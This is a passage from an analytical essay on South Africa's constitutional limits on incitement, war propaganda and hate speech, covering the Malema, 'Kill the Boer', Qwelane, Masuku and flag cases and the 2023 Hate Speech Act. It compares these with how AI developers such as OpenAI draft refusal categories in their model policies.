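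Mogoeng replied that requiring intention and proof beyond reasonable doubt could not make this offence constitutional, since almost every crime requires both, and that prosecutors' good sense could not save an unconstitutional law either. Many South Africans cannot afford a lawyer, and an arrest and trial can ruin someone who is eventually acquitted. His reply also exposes a weakness in Majiedt's evidence. Law reports record cases that reached a judgment, so they would not show how many people the police arrested and released, or how many kept quiet to avoid trouble.

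Majiedt's criticism of the remedy is harder to answer. Although "serious offence" is narrower than "any offence", an ordinary person can find out what counts as an offence but cannot reliably tell which offences are serious. He warned that the Court risked replacing overbreadth with vagueness, which is particularly worrying in a law that can send people to prison. He also thought that elected lawmakers should have chosen among the several possible ways to narrow the offence.

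According to the justice minister, Kubayi (2026), in *Minister Mmamoloko Kubayi provides an update on key legislative amendment bills*, Parliament missed its November 2022 deadline and the word the Court had added became permanent. On 11 August 2026 she announced that the cabinet had approved a replacement Bill, which would repeal the 1956 Act and define a serious offence as one that appears in a schedule to the Bill and can carry more than six months in prison. Ten days later, almost six years after the judgment, the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *Publication of Explanatory Summary of the Conspiracy, Instigation and Incitement to Commit* (2026) gave notice that the minister intended to introduce the Bill in the National Assembly "shortly".

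AI developers face the same drafting choice. A refusal category for "encouraging illegal activity" would cover a leaflet for a toll boycott and many historical calls to civil disobedience. Changing it to "serious illegal activity" would allow the leaflet, but graders would then have to guess whether trespass, graffiti or blocking a road counts as serious. A list of offences, like the Bill's schedule, takes longer to write and will omit something that someone later wants included. But users and graders can check in advance whether an offence is on the list, and a developer can amend it much faster than Parliament has amended this law.

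### "Kill the Boer"

The long dispute over the anti-apartheid song "Dubula ibhunu" shows how much the meaning of violent words can depend on their setting. The title is usually translated as "Kill the Boer". "Boer" is Afrikaans for farmer and also a name for Afrikaners, white South Africans who speak Afrikaans. Courts considered the song under the hate speech section of the Equality Act of 2000, which does not require imminent violence. They still had to decide whether someone singing about shooting people was calling for it, and the same question arises under section 16(2)(b).

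AfriForum, a group that campaigns for minority rights, first complained when Malema was singing the song at meetings of the ANC's youth league. In 2011 the Equality Court ruled for AfriForum and banned Malema and the ANC from singing it at any public or private meeting they held. They appealed, but the parties settled in 2012. AfriForum gave up the order, and the ANC and Malema agreed to encourage their supporters to show restraint.

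Malema kept singing the song after founding the EFF, sometimes replacing "kill" with "kiss". AfriForum complained again in 2020, and this time the Equality Court dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected AfriForum's appeal in *AfriForum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2024).

The 2011 and 2024 rulings differ partly because the law changed. The 2011 court gave weight to evidence that members of minority communities found the song harmful or hurtful. In *Qwelane* (2021), the Constitutional Court removed "hurtful" from the statute and held that judges should ask how a reasonable person would understand the words. Neither the speaker's private intention nor the targeted group's feelings could be decisive.

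The appeal judges imagined a listener who was reasonably well informed about South African politics. This person would know that the EFF campaigns on land, that Malema likes to provoke, and that the song came from the struggle against apartheid. Professor Gunner, an expert on political song, testified that South Africans have used songs to demand change for at least a century, and that performers mimic shooting as part of the tradition. The judges concluded that such a listener would hear Malema promoting his party with an old protest song, not telling anyone to shoot a farmer.

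AfriForum relied on *Hotz v University of Cape Town*, an earlier case about a T-shirt painted with the words "kill all whites". A small "s" before "kill" supposedly turned the slogan into "skill all whites", but hardly anyone would have noticed it. The court had treated the shirt as incitement to violence. The judges in the song case distinguished *Hotz* because nothing about the shirt gave its message a non-literal meaning.

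Their reasoning is persuasive for the six performances at party rallies and similar events, but less so for the seventh. In October 2020, Malema led the song in Senekal, where the EFF, AfriForum and other groups had gathered after the murder of a young farm manager, Brendin Horner. At the same protest, the EFF politician Mbuyiseni Ndlozi sang another song, which translates as "burn these Boers". The Supreme Court of Appeal described the gathering as highly charged, but saw no reason to treat the singing there differently. But if a familiar song can ever set off immediate violence, it could have done so there, where angry opponents were facing each other and the song was about the subject of the protest.

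AfriForum weakened its own case by claiming that arsonists set fire to several farms after Ndlozi's song, when the evidence showed that the fires were not in or near the district. It also conceded at the hearing that other people could sing the same songs in other circumstances without committing hate speech. The judges therefore decided only whether these performances were hate speech, and did not give permission for every future one.

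On 27 March 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal because it found no reasonable prospect of success (Qodashe, 2025, *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling*). The 2024 ruling therefore stands, but the highest court has not issued a full judgment explaining how far it extends. A legal commentator in Daily Maverick (2025) found it astonishing that the Court had not thought such a controversial case worth a full judgment.

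### Killing "at some point"

Five months later, Malema lost a different case, over a speech in his own words. In 2020, EFF supporters and residents had clashed outside Brackenfell High School in the Western Cape after allegations that a school event had excluded people by race. At a rally in October 2022, Malema spoke about a white man who had allegedly assaulted party members at Brackenfell. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *When Context Trumps History* quotes the speech, in which he told supporters that they must never be afraid to kill, because a revolution requires killing "at some point".

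The South African Human Rights Commission took Malema to the Equality Court after complaints from the public, and the court ruled against him on 27 August 2025, according to the commission's statement (SAHRC, 2025). Judge Mark Sher found that the speech amounted to "an exhortation to kill white males" who had taken part in the Brackenfell incident (East Coast Radio, *Malema found guilty of hate speech by Equality Court*). The EFF said the next day that it had instructed its lawyers to challenge the ruling in the Supreme Court of Appeal (Mail & Guardian, *EFF to appeal Equality Court hate speech ruling against Malema*, 2025).

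Malema was speaking at much the same kind of event as in the song case. But this time he was talking about killing in connection with a recent fight and particular people who had been in it, rather than performing a song with a known history. This made a figurative reading much harder to defend.

Even so, the speech might well fall outside section 16(2)(b). Killing "at some point" is hardly imminent, and the clash at the school had happened nearly two years earlier. The Equality Act could reach the speech because it covers incitement to harm regardless of how soon the harm will come. A developer who kept only the exclusion for imminent violence would have no rule against a model drafting the speech.

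### Posts during the July 2021 unrest

Timing was much less of an obstacle in July 2021. After former president Jacob Zuma went to prison for contempt of court, rioting and looting spread through KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng, and more than 350 people died. Prosecutors charged several people with inciting public violence, partly over their social media posts. One was Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, who also faced a charge under anti-terrorism law. She pleaded not guilty when her trial opened in Durban in November 2025.

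The Court had already limited the offence of incitement to inciting serious crimes, but that would not have been much of a defence here, because public violence appears in the first of the Criminal Procedure Act's lists that Mogoeng recommended as a guide to which crimes are serious.

In prosecutions like these, incitement is likely to be the harder element to prove. Suppose someone shares a video of a burning truck with the caption "Well done". The caption literally praises a past act, and a week after the riots it would do no more than that. But if the person posts it while trucks are burning, and their followers live along the same road, it can encourage them to burn the next one. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the person intended this.

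### How the clause differs from *Brandenburg*

The South African exclusion covers only incitement of imminent violence, so it is narrower than the American rule in *Brandenburg v Ohio*, which covers incitement of any imminent lawless action. A speaker who urges a crowd to occupy an empty building immediately may meet the American test without inciting violence. But the exclusion is wider in one respect, because the wording of section 16(2)(b), unlike *Brandenburg*, does not require that anyone is likely to obey.

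The larger difference is in how the two systems treat expression that remains protected. Under *Brandenburg*, a state generally may not punish advocacy that does not meet its test for incitement, whereas South Africa may still punish incitement that falls outside section 16(2)(b) if it can justify the law under the limitation test. An American court would probably protect Malema's general calls to occupy land, since he named neither a time nor a particular place. A South African court would first have to decide whether trespass is a serious offence. A developer that made section 16(2)(b) its only rule on incitement would therefore follow the American approach more than the South African one.

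The EFF had relied on American law to argue that the state should criminalise only incitement to serious offences or imminent violence. Majiedt called the United States an outlier. He cited many examples from elsewhere, including a British conviction for selling motorists a device that detected speed traps and a European decision upholding the conviction of a pacifist who had urged soldiers not to serve in Northern Ireland. He concluded that most democracies punish incitement without requiring that the crime be serious or imminent. His survey is less one-sided than he suggested, because one of the German provisions he cited applies to attempts to incite a felony and so requires a serious crime.

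### Propaganda for war

Section 16(2)(a) reads only "propaganda for war". Unlike the other two exclusions, it does not mention incitement, imminence or harm. Read literally, it could cover a newspaper column in favour of sending troops abroad or a recruiting poster from 1914.

South African courts have done little to narrow the meaning of "propaganda for war". Mogoeng's remark about words "meant to cause" war suggests that the speaker must be trying to start a war, and he also referred to incitement to cause war. But the remark carries limited weight because he was explaining the structure of section 16 in a case about trespass.

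The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 11* gives a fuller reading of the treaty provision from which the drafters took the phrase. The committee applies the provision to propaganda that threatens or results in an act of aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter, but not to advocacy of self-defence or of a people's right to self-determination. South African courts must consider international law when they interpret the Bill of Rights, so this reading would carry some weight, though it wouldn't bind them.

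On the committee's reading, a speech urging a government to seize a neighbour's oilfields would qualify as propaganda for war, but a speech urging it to resist an invasion would not. This distinction makes the exclusion more reasonable but harder to apply, because governments that start wars commonly call them self-defence. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers civil war, which does not fit easily into rules about aggression between states. A developer that borrowed only the words "propaganda for war" would be adopting the least tested part of the clause.

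### What the words alone can show

A reader who has only a text in front of them can assess some of these elements better than others.

| Element | What the text can show | What depends on speaker, audience and moment |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Whether it calls on others to act | Whether the speaker means it, and whether it reaches anyone |
| Violence | Which act it names, such as shooting, burning or occupying | Whether the audience takes the words literally |
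| Imminence | Words such as "now" or "tonight" | Whether people receive it when and where they could act on it |
| Propaganda for war | Whether it supports an attack, and on whom | Whether the war would be aggression or self-defence |

Incitement and violence are easiest to judge when the writing is direct. "Burn down the depot" is a call to act, and the act is violent. Imminence is the hardest element to judge from the words alone. "Burn it down tonight" may be a line from a play or a message first read a year later. "Now is the time" may be an empty slogan in a party manifesto but an instruction when said to a crowd outside a police station.

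The text doesn't show how much influence the speaker has. Mogoeng believed that leaders have a heavier responsibility for their words because followers may act on them without much thought. A sentence is less dangerous coming from an unknown account with four followers than from a leader, though the intention may be just as clear.

A court may take violent words literally when the setting gives them no other meaning, as the court in *Hotz* did with the words on a T-shirt. The judges knew that someone had worn the shirt where others could see it, but a request to a model for a slogan may not indicate whether anyone else will read it.

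## Advocacy of hatred that incites harm

Expression falls within section 16(2)(c) only if it has five features at once: advocacy, hatred, a listed ground, incitement and harm.

A pamphlet that calls a religious minority vermin and tells readers to smash its members' shop windows has all five features. A historian who reprints it in a book about the town isn't advocating hatred. A pamphlet that asks readers to boycott the shops because the owners underpay their staff expresses no hatred, and one that abuses the supporters of a football club isn't based on a listed ground.

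The pamphlet is harder to classify if it only calls the minority vermin. The answer depends on whether vilifying a group can by itself be "incitement" and on how much "harm" covers, and the Constitution defines neither term. The Constitutional Court discussed both in *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission* (2021), but it was interpreting section 10(1) of the Equality Act, which only partly overlaps with the constitutional clause.

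### The column

Jon Qwelane was a well-known journalist and a veteran of the struggle against apartheid. On 20 July 2008 the Sunday Sun published his column "Call me names – but gay is not okay". The newspaper had about 2.5 million readers, most of them black people living in townships. Politicsweb's *Jon Qwelane vs the SAHRC & Co* (2021) reproduces the judgment, which quotes the column at length.

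Qwelane complained about men kissing in public. He praised Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, for his stance on homosexuals, whom Mugabe had compared to animals. Qwelane hoped politicians would rewrite the Constitution to end same-sex marriage, and asked how long it would be before someone demanded to marry an animal. The newspaper printed a cartoon of a man marrying a goat beside the column. Qwelane had neither drawn nor seen the cartoon.

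The South African Human Rights Commission received 350 complaints about the column, the most it had then received about a single incident, and took Qwelane to the Equality Court. Its witnesses described rapes and other attacks on black lesbians, and police who showed little interest in investigating them. One woman testified behind closed doors because she feared reprisals. She had not bothered to report some of the attacks on her because "the law does not protect people like me". Qwelane's only witness, a production editor at the newspaper, conceded that the column should never have appeared.

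Qwelane argued that he had expressed a strident opinion but not urged anyone to harm gay people. Read literally, the column supports him, because the only action it calls for is a constitutional amendment, which anyone in a democracy may propose.

### Three items and two semicolons

As Parliament enacted it, section 10(1) listed three intentions: to "be hurtful", to "be harmful or to incite harm", and to "promote or propagate hatred". It forbade people to publish, propagate, advocate or communicate words against any person, based on a prohibited ground, that "could reasonably be construed to demonstrate a clear intention" of the listed kind. Only semicolons separated the three, with no "and" or "or" to show whether one was enough. A proviso in section 12 exempted genuine art, academic inquiry, and fair and accurate reporting in the public interest.

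The High Court read the items together and ruled against Qwelane. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Appeal read them as alternatives, which made merely hurtful words unlawful. It held the section unconstitutional and proposed replacing it with a near copy of section 16(2)(c) that added sexual orientation to the four grounds. A developer that borrowed the clause as a rule would be doing roughly the same thing. The commission objected that a copy would drop most of the groups the Act protected, along with the exemption for journalists and artists.

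The Constitutional Court did not adopt the copied wording. Justice Majiedt, writing for all eight judges, thought that the absence of both "and" and "or" between the listed items did not settle how to read them. Reading them as alternatives would have made the section unconstitutional, so he read them together. Words are therefore hate speech under the Act only if they show a clear intention both to promote hatred and to harm or incite harm.

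The test is what intention a reasonable reader would see in the words. Majiedt rejected a test based on the targeted group's perceptions because it would let oversensitive people sue over trivial remarks, and one based on what the speaker privately meant because he considered it too demanding for a civil claim. In applying the reasonable-reader test, he considered Qwelane's standing, the setting, the impact of the column and the likelihood of harm. Qwelane was a respected commentator writing for township readers, and his own witness testified that it was very hard to be gay in a township at the time.

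Marais (2023), in *Hate Speech in the Equality Act Following the Constitutional Court Judgment*, agrees with the objective test but thinks the Court was wrong to treat the speaker's purpose as irrelevant. She imagines a painting of slaves being treated cruelly. A gallery that displays it in good faith is not committing hate speech, even if some visitors suffer psychological harm and others are left with racist feelings. Someone who leaves the same painting on the doorstep of a black person who has just moved into a hostile white neighbourhood may well be committing hate speech. If a courier delivers it there by mistake, the recipient may be just as distressed, but nobody intended harm. Marais therefore wants judges to ask what a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have foreseen.

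Her example is awkward for AI developers, because a model asked for that painting produces the same image in all three cases.

### Why "hurtful" had to go

The parties could not explain how "hurtful" differed from "harmful". The commission suggested that harm was deeper and more lasting, then conceded at the hearing that the two overlapped considerably. The High Court had taken "harmful" to mean physical harm, but Majiedt pointed out that words cannot cause physical harm by themselves. If the two terms meant the same thing, one was redundant, and if "hurtful" meant something milder, it set too low a threshold for prohibiting speech. Ordinary people could not tell which words would break the law, so he held that "hurtful" was unconstitutionally vague.

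He also applied the limitation test to the word "hurtful". The section was meant to prevent the spread of hatred against a group, which hurtful speech doesn't necessarily cause, and Parliament had the obvious milder option of leaving the word out.

This second argument is hard to reconcile with his reading of the section. If a complainant has to prove every item, "hurtful" is another requirement, so it cannot have made the ban wider. Majiedt noticed that the word would add a requirement but still treated it as lowering the threshold. The vagueness finding is more convincing, and more useful to anyone drafting a refusal category. If a policy lists "hurtful, harmful or degrading" content, graders may look for differences between the words that the drafter never intended.

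In *A Duty Perspective on the Hate Speech Prohibition in the Equality Act*, published before the ruling, Marais (2021) defended the whole section, including "hurtful", as a way of enforcing everyone's duty to treat others with equal respect. Two years later she accepted the word's removal because the Court had defined "harmful" so broadly that "hurtful" was no longer needed.

The judgment then gives two versions of the repaired section. The Court's order forbids words that show a clear intention both to spread hatred and to harm or incite harm. Paragraph 162 leaves out hatred, which would undo the reading that Majiedt had just defended. The order is the binding part, so hatred remains a requirement. De Vos (2021), in *Hate speech and the right to freedom of expression*, welcomed the ruling overall but found some of its reasoning confusing and the two versions worrying. The Court gave Parliament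 24 months to amend the section, after which the order's wording would become final.

Qwelane had died in December 2020, so he could not be ordered to apologise, but the Court still declared his column hate speech. It did not consider it unfair to apply the revised section to him, because the parts he had breached were already in the Act when he wrote the column.

### Sexual orientation and the closed list

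Sexual orientation is not among the four grounds in section 16(2)(c), so the column was protected expression, however hateful. The Radio 786 case requires any restriction beyond the exclusions to pass the limitation test, so the state had to justify the Equality Act's ban on hate speech about gay people under that test.

Majiedt dealt with this in two short paragraphs. He thought the ban proportionate because the law could not protect gay and lesbian people without prohibiting hate speech based on sexual orientation, and he could think of no milder means. That argument would work for any group. The testimony about rapes, beatings and indifferent police is a much stronger justification, because it shows why this group needed protection. Qwelane did not contest the point, so the ruling is little guide to how the Court would treat a ground that someone seriously opposed.

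Some of the Equality Act's other grounds would be more contentious. As enacted, it named sixteen, including age, disability, language, conscience and belief. Majiedt acknowledged well-founded fears that "conscience" and "belief" could restrict free expression too much. Some of the organisations that joined the case as friends of the court had raised this issue, but the lower courts had not considered it, so he left it to Parliament.

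The Act also covers unnamed grounds if discrimination on them causes systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or affects people's rights as seriously as discrimination on a named ground. Majiedt upheld this open-ended provision, although the Court had no evidence about any particular group it might cover.

In 1995 the ANC wanted an open-ended list in the Constitution itself, but the drafters chose a closed one. *Qwelane* shows that the closed list does less damage than it might, because Parliament can protect a missing group by ordinary law if it gives good reasons. A developer who copied only the four grounds would have no similar way to add missing groups. The developer's model would decline to write a leaflet inciting people to drive Hindus out of their jobs, but would write the same leaflet about gay people, disabled people or foreigners.

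Adding grounds to the list can make a policy too broad. If it protects "belief" without qualification, graders may apply it to fierce criticism of communism or astrology. The developer can avoid this by requiring evidence for each ground it adds, such as records of attacks on people or of their exclusion from work and housing. The appropriate grounds will also vary by country. Caste is not on the constitutional list, but a developer with many users in India would have good reason to include it.

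### How closely the clause is tied to harm

After *Qwelane*, the link to harm in section 16(2)(c) is looser than the wording suggests. This matters for its use as a template, because the section appeals partly by seeming to exclude hateful opinions from protection only when someone uses them to incite harm.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had found no evidence connecting the column to any later attack. In paragraphs 107 to 111, Majiedt held that the law requires no such connection, because the state has to prevent discrimination as well as respond to it. The ordinary crime of incitement doesn't depend on what the listener does either. Majiedt added later that victims of anti-gay violence are often reluctant to report it, so the absence of evidence proves little.

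It is more surprising that the column counted as incitement at all. Majiedt relied on the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that people can incite hatred without calling for violence or any other crime. He found "a reasonable apprehension" that the column had encouraged discrimination, hostility and violence at a time when attacks on gay people were already common. Incitement in the older criminal cases meant trying to influence someone to commit a crime, but under *Qwelane* a writer can incite harm by making a hostile audience more hostile.

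Majiedt also defined harm much more broadly than violence, reading "harmful" to mean "deep emotional and psychological harm that severely undermines the dignity of the targeted group". He cited an earlier case, *SAHRC v Khumalo*, which had described several kinds of harm: readers may feel encouraged to shun or abuse the group, its members may become demoralised or reply with abuse of their own, and the country may become more divided. Members can become demoralised even if nobody acts on what they have read.

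The Act refers to words intended "to be harmful or to incite harm", so Majiedt accepted in paragraph 112 that harmful words may be enough even if they incite nobody, provided they also promote hatred.

Section 16(2)(c) has no such alternative, since it requires advocacy that "constitutes incitement to cause harm". On the approach in the Radio 786 case, the state should have had to justify a ban on hateful words that harm without inciting harm, but Majiedt did not require this. He said the Act's phrase could be read to align with the constitutional exclusion, and applied the limitation test only to "hurtful" and to sexual orientation. This is probably the weakest step in the judgment. According to Marais, the Constitution protects most of the expression that section 10(1) regulates. If she is right, the Court approved a large extension beyond the constitutional exclusion without requiring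 the state to justify it.

The claim that the exclusion is tied to harm therefore fits the constitutional text better than the statute. Marais reads section 16(2)(c) as covering only expression extreme enough to fall under the criminal law. She identifies such expression using the factors in the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document on incitement to hatred. These are the social context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and reach of the words, and how likely and imminent the harm is. Even so, she thinks Qwelane's column was extreme enough to justify a criminal investigation. A developer who tells graders to look for an explicit call to act would be using a narrower rule than either Marais or the Court.

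### Hatred, and who is speaking about whom

If incitement needs no call to act and harm includes emotional harm, the rule needs a strict definition of "hatred" to stay narrow. Majiedt took the definition from the Supreme Court of Canada, which limits hatred to "detestation" and "vilification". Under that definition, the speaker has to present a group's members as dangerous, lawless or unworthy of acceptance, in a way that risks provoking discrimination against them. Words that only discredit, humiliate or offend the group do not qualify.

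Marais thinks that Qwelane could lawfully have published his opposition to same-sex marriage, but broke the law by comparing gay people to animals. A model could apply the same distinction by writing a newspaper column against same-sex marriage, even one that upset many readers, but declining to compare gay people to animals. Graders can see such a comparison in the text, but can only guess how it would affect an unknown audience. They would still have to recognise when a novelist is writing a bigot's dialogue.

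De Vos sees the Court's attention to inequality between groups as the main advance in *Qwelane*. He argues that abuse does more harm when it reinforces a group's already low position. A white South African who uses a racial slur to humiliate black people therefore causes more intense harm than a black South African who calls white people "Boers" and accuses them of stealing the land. He adds that context can change the assessment in any given case.

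A South African court can hear evidence about one society, but a model has users in many countries, and a religious group that dominates one country may be persecuted in another. The developer can avoid this problem for direct calls to attack people by having the model decline them whoever the target is. The problem remains under a rule that depends on how deeply the words would hurt, because that depends partly on the group's position.

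The free-expression side wanted to keep closer to the constitutional wording. Seven organisations joined the case as friends of the court, and all except the Freedom of Expression Institute and Media Monitoring Africa argued that the Supreme Court of Appeal had been wrong about the section's constitutionality. Media Monitoring Africa rejected an absolutist view of free speech but still thought the section was unconstitutional. Qwelane's lawyers argued that vague, broad wording would frighten people into silence, and that Parliament could protect more groups by adding them one at a time to the test in section 16(2)(c).

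That proposal has considerable merit as a pattern for refusals because it covers the missing groups without weakening the requirement of incitement. But it would leave a developer with no hatred rule against text that vilifies a group without inciting anyone, and such text may include much of what the developer's users and the targeted groups care about. To decline such text, the developer would have to justify a separate category for it.

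### "Zionists" and a flag

Two other disputes show how hard it can be to apply the separate elements. In 2009, shortly after a war in Gaza, Bongani Masuku, an official of the trade union federation COSATU, wrote on a blog that Zionists belonged to the era of their friend Hitler and should be made to suffer. At a meeting at the University of the Witwatersrand, he also threatened supporters of Israel with unpleasant consequences. The commission brought a hate speech case on behalf of the South African Jewish Board of Deputies.

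In 2022 the Constitutional Court found that Masuku's blog post was hate speech and his statements at the university were not. Zionism is a political position, and someone can oppose it without hating Jews. But the Court thought a reasonable reader would conclude from the post's reference to Hitler that Masuku meant Jewish people. Although his remarks at the university were threatening, the Court did not find the same link to a prohibited ground in them.

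Marais finds some support in the ruling for her view of intention. The Court said it would have reached the same result if it had considered Masuku's possible purpose, because nothing suggested that he was unaware of what his words meant or how people would probably take them.

A list of forbidden words would not have separated these statements. A model that declined every hostile sentence about Zionists would suppress political argument, while one that treated "Zionist" as always political would write antisemitic text for anyone who replaced "Jews" with "Zionists". The university statements also show why a policy needs a separate category for threats. Without one, graders will be tempted to stretch the hatred category to cover any threat they dislike.

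The other dispute concerned South Africa's apartheid-era national flag. After people displayed it at protests against farm murders in 2017, the Nelson Mandela Foundation asked the Equality Court to declare its gratuitous display hate speech. AfriForum opposed the application, arguing in part that section 10(1) refers to "words" and a flag contains none. The Equality Court ruled for the foundation in 2019, while allowing genuine artistic, academic and journalistic uses, and the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on public displays in 2023. In *Qwelane*, Majiedt endorsed the Equality Court's view that "words" includes the ideas behind them and non-verbal expression.

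A flag has no words to identify a target or call for action, so its message depends on what people know about it and where someone flies it. At a protest, black South Africans can reasonably understand it as a wish to restore white rule. That makes it easy to call the flag harmful in Majiedt's sense, but it is much harder to see how it incites anyone. The ruling therefore fits the Equality Act, under which harm without incitement can be enough, better than it fits section 16(2)(c).

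Banning an image model from drawing the flag would be too broad, because textbook publishers and film-makers need accurate pictures of it. A request for the flag alone doesn't show how it will be used, but a request to put it on a banner reading "Bring it back" gives some of that context.

### The crime that has not started

Parliament has also passed a statute that makes hate speech a crime, but it is not yet in force. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act* in May 2024, and it needs regulations before it can take effect. The Department of Justice and Constitutional Development published its *Invitation for Public Comments on the Draft Regulations* (2025) in November 2025. In May 2026 an article in Daily Maverick complained that the government had condemned a wave of xenophobia without bringing the Act into force. The draft regulations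 were still with the ministry in September, according to SAnews' *NTT reaffirms commitment to equality and protection of LGBTIQ rights* (2026).

On 2 December, De Barros (2026) reported in *South Africa's Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act Could Finally Come Into Force in 2027* that the department had since tabled them in Parliament. If Parliament does not approve them within 60 days, the Act treats them as approved. A state law adviser expected the Act to start in January 2027, or February at the latest.

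The *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023* (LawLibrary, 2023) closely follows the wording of *Qwelane* but changes the grounds and the penalty.

| | Section 16(2)(c) | Equality Act after *Qwelane* | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Removes constitutional protection | Civil remedies, such as an apology | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both |
| Grounds | Four | A long list, plus comparable grounds | Ten |
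| Hatred | Required | Required | Required |
| Link to harm | Must incite harm | Must be harmful or incite harm | Must be harmful or incite harm |
| Exemptions | None stated | Genuine art, scholarship and reporting | The same, plus religious teaching, unless it incites harm |

The ten grounds include sexual orientation, gender identity, albinism, and nationality or migrant status, which the constitutional list omits. Parliament evidently chose to leave out disability, age and political affiliation, even though they count under the same Act when a court decides whether an assault or other offence is a hate crime.

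The Act defines harm as a substantial detriment to people's feelings, minds, bodies, social position or finances that "objectively and severely undermines the human dignity" of its targets. It separately defines social detriment as detriment that undermines "social cohesion". The apartheid censorship law and the old broadcasting code similarly covered relations between sections of the population. The new Act is much narrower, because a prosecutor would also have to show hatred on a listed ground and a severe injury to dignity.

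The 2023 Act's treatment of intention may cause more trouble. In *Qwelane*, Majiedt accepted a reasonable reader's view of the speaker's intention partly because the Equality Act provided civil remedies, and he cited the Rabat Plan's advice to keep criminal punishment as a last resort. The 2023 Act punishes anyone who "intentionally" communicates something that could reasonably be construed to show an intention to promote hatred and to cause or incite harm. On one reading, prosecutors need to prove only that the accused meant to communicate the words and that a reasonable reader could find that intention in them. Courts could instead require proof that the accused actually had that intention. A Director of Public Prosecutions will have to approve every prosecution, but the Constitutional Court held in Malema's challenge to the incitement law that prosecutors' good judgment cannot make an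 unconstitutional offence valid.

The exemptions protect people acting in good faith in art, scholarship, reporting and religious teaching, provided the expression "does not advocate hatred that constitutes incitement to cause harm". Parliament set this limit in almost the same words as the Constitution. A preacher or playwright may therefore have a defence for words that are harmful and promote hatred, but not for advocating hatred that incites harm. A refusal policy could make the same division by allowing exceptions for fiction and scholarship in its wider category on vilification but none for text that incites harm. It would then have to state whether incitement requires a call to act, because on the *Qwelane* approach a sermon or a speech in a play might incite harm without one.

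## What published AI policies refuse

In October 2025, OpenAI's rules for its models barred any insult aimed at a protected group, even if it didn't urge anyone to act. Section 16(2)(c) excludes from protection only advocacy of hatred that incites harm, so a developer following the South African pattern would have to justify a ban on insults separately. OpenAI's rules on encouraging crime were also broader than section 16(2), but they were narrower on propaganda for war, which no rule mentioned.

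### The current Model Spec

OpenAI often revises the Model Spec, its specification for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. By contrast, changing section 16 of South Africa's constitution would take a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces.

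The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most other rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

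OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and no user or business can switch them off. Only OpenAI can vary system-level rules. Developer-level defaults, user-level defaults and guidelines rank below these. People can override the defaults by saying so, and even a hint in the conversation can override a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

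Mowshowitz found a shift in the stated purpose of root rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described them as mostly stopping a model from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, violating laws or undermining the ranking itself. The new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on violating the law and exposing private information. He thinks this is a change for the worse, and the South African cases give some support to that view. In Malema's case, Mogoeng found crime prevention too general a reason for restricting speech. Illegality is likewise too general a reason for refusing, since laws differ in quality and some countries make it a crime to insult the president.

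The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules partly addressed the problem of bad local laws. If a country's law forced a model to leave out more than those rules required, the model had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why. The user could then at least see that a government, not the developer, had caused the omission.

OpenAI also commits to a few "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026. Its models should never be used to facilitate severe harms such as genocide, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance, or for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation. These commitments are closer in spirit to section 16(2) than the detailed rules on hatred are, because they are about helping people do serious harm, and none of them mentions insult or offence.

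Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious fault for anyone drafting a refusal category, because an example of a model declining to write a leaflet in favour of a massacre won't help a grader mark a satirical poem about one.

He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the gap between the two approaches widened in 2026. Comparing a document with section 16(2) clause by clause works best when the document consists of rules. The more a developer relies on its model's character, the less an outsider can learn from the text about which requests the model will decline.

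The detailed rules discussed below come from an earlier version of the document, dated October 2025, and OpenAI may have reworded any of them since.

### Sorting by excuse

In 2025, OpenAI divided the content its models should not generate into three groups, according to the exceptions allowed. "Prohibited" content had no exceptions and included only sexual content involving minors, real or fictional. "Restricted" content included dangerous instructions, private information, and political messages designed to manipulate a particular group. A model could handle it only when working on text the user had supplied. "Sensitive" content, which included erotica, extreme gore, hateful material and praise for violent extremism, was also allowed where the context called for it, such as in a history lesson.

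OpenAI assumed refusal as the default and grouped content by the exceptions to it. These groups do not correspond to South Africa's three constitutional tiers, which are based on how much justification the state needs to restrict expression.

OpenAI's rules and section 16(2) of South Africa's constitution treat hatred and sexual material involving children in almost opposite ways. Hatred is one of only three things that section 16(2) names, but OpenAI put it in the group with the most exceptions. OpenAI's rules allowed no exceptions for sexual material involving children, which section 16(2) does not mention.

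OpenAI's order makes sense because teachers, historians, reporters and content moderators have to quote hateful language, while hardly anyone has an honest use for a sexual story about a child. The danger of a kind of content is therefore a poor guide to how many exceptions it needs. South Africa's broadcasting regulator made a similar judgement with its exemptions for documentaries and drama.

Even when banning child sexual content, OpenAI had to specify that a model could discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way for sex education or when someone described what had happened to them. Without that clarification, a model might have turned away a teenager trying to report a teacher for abuse.

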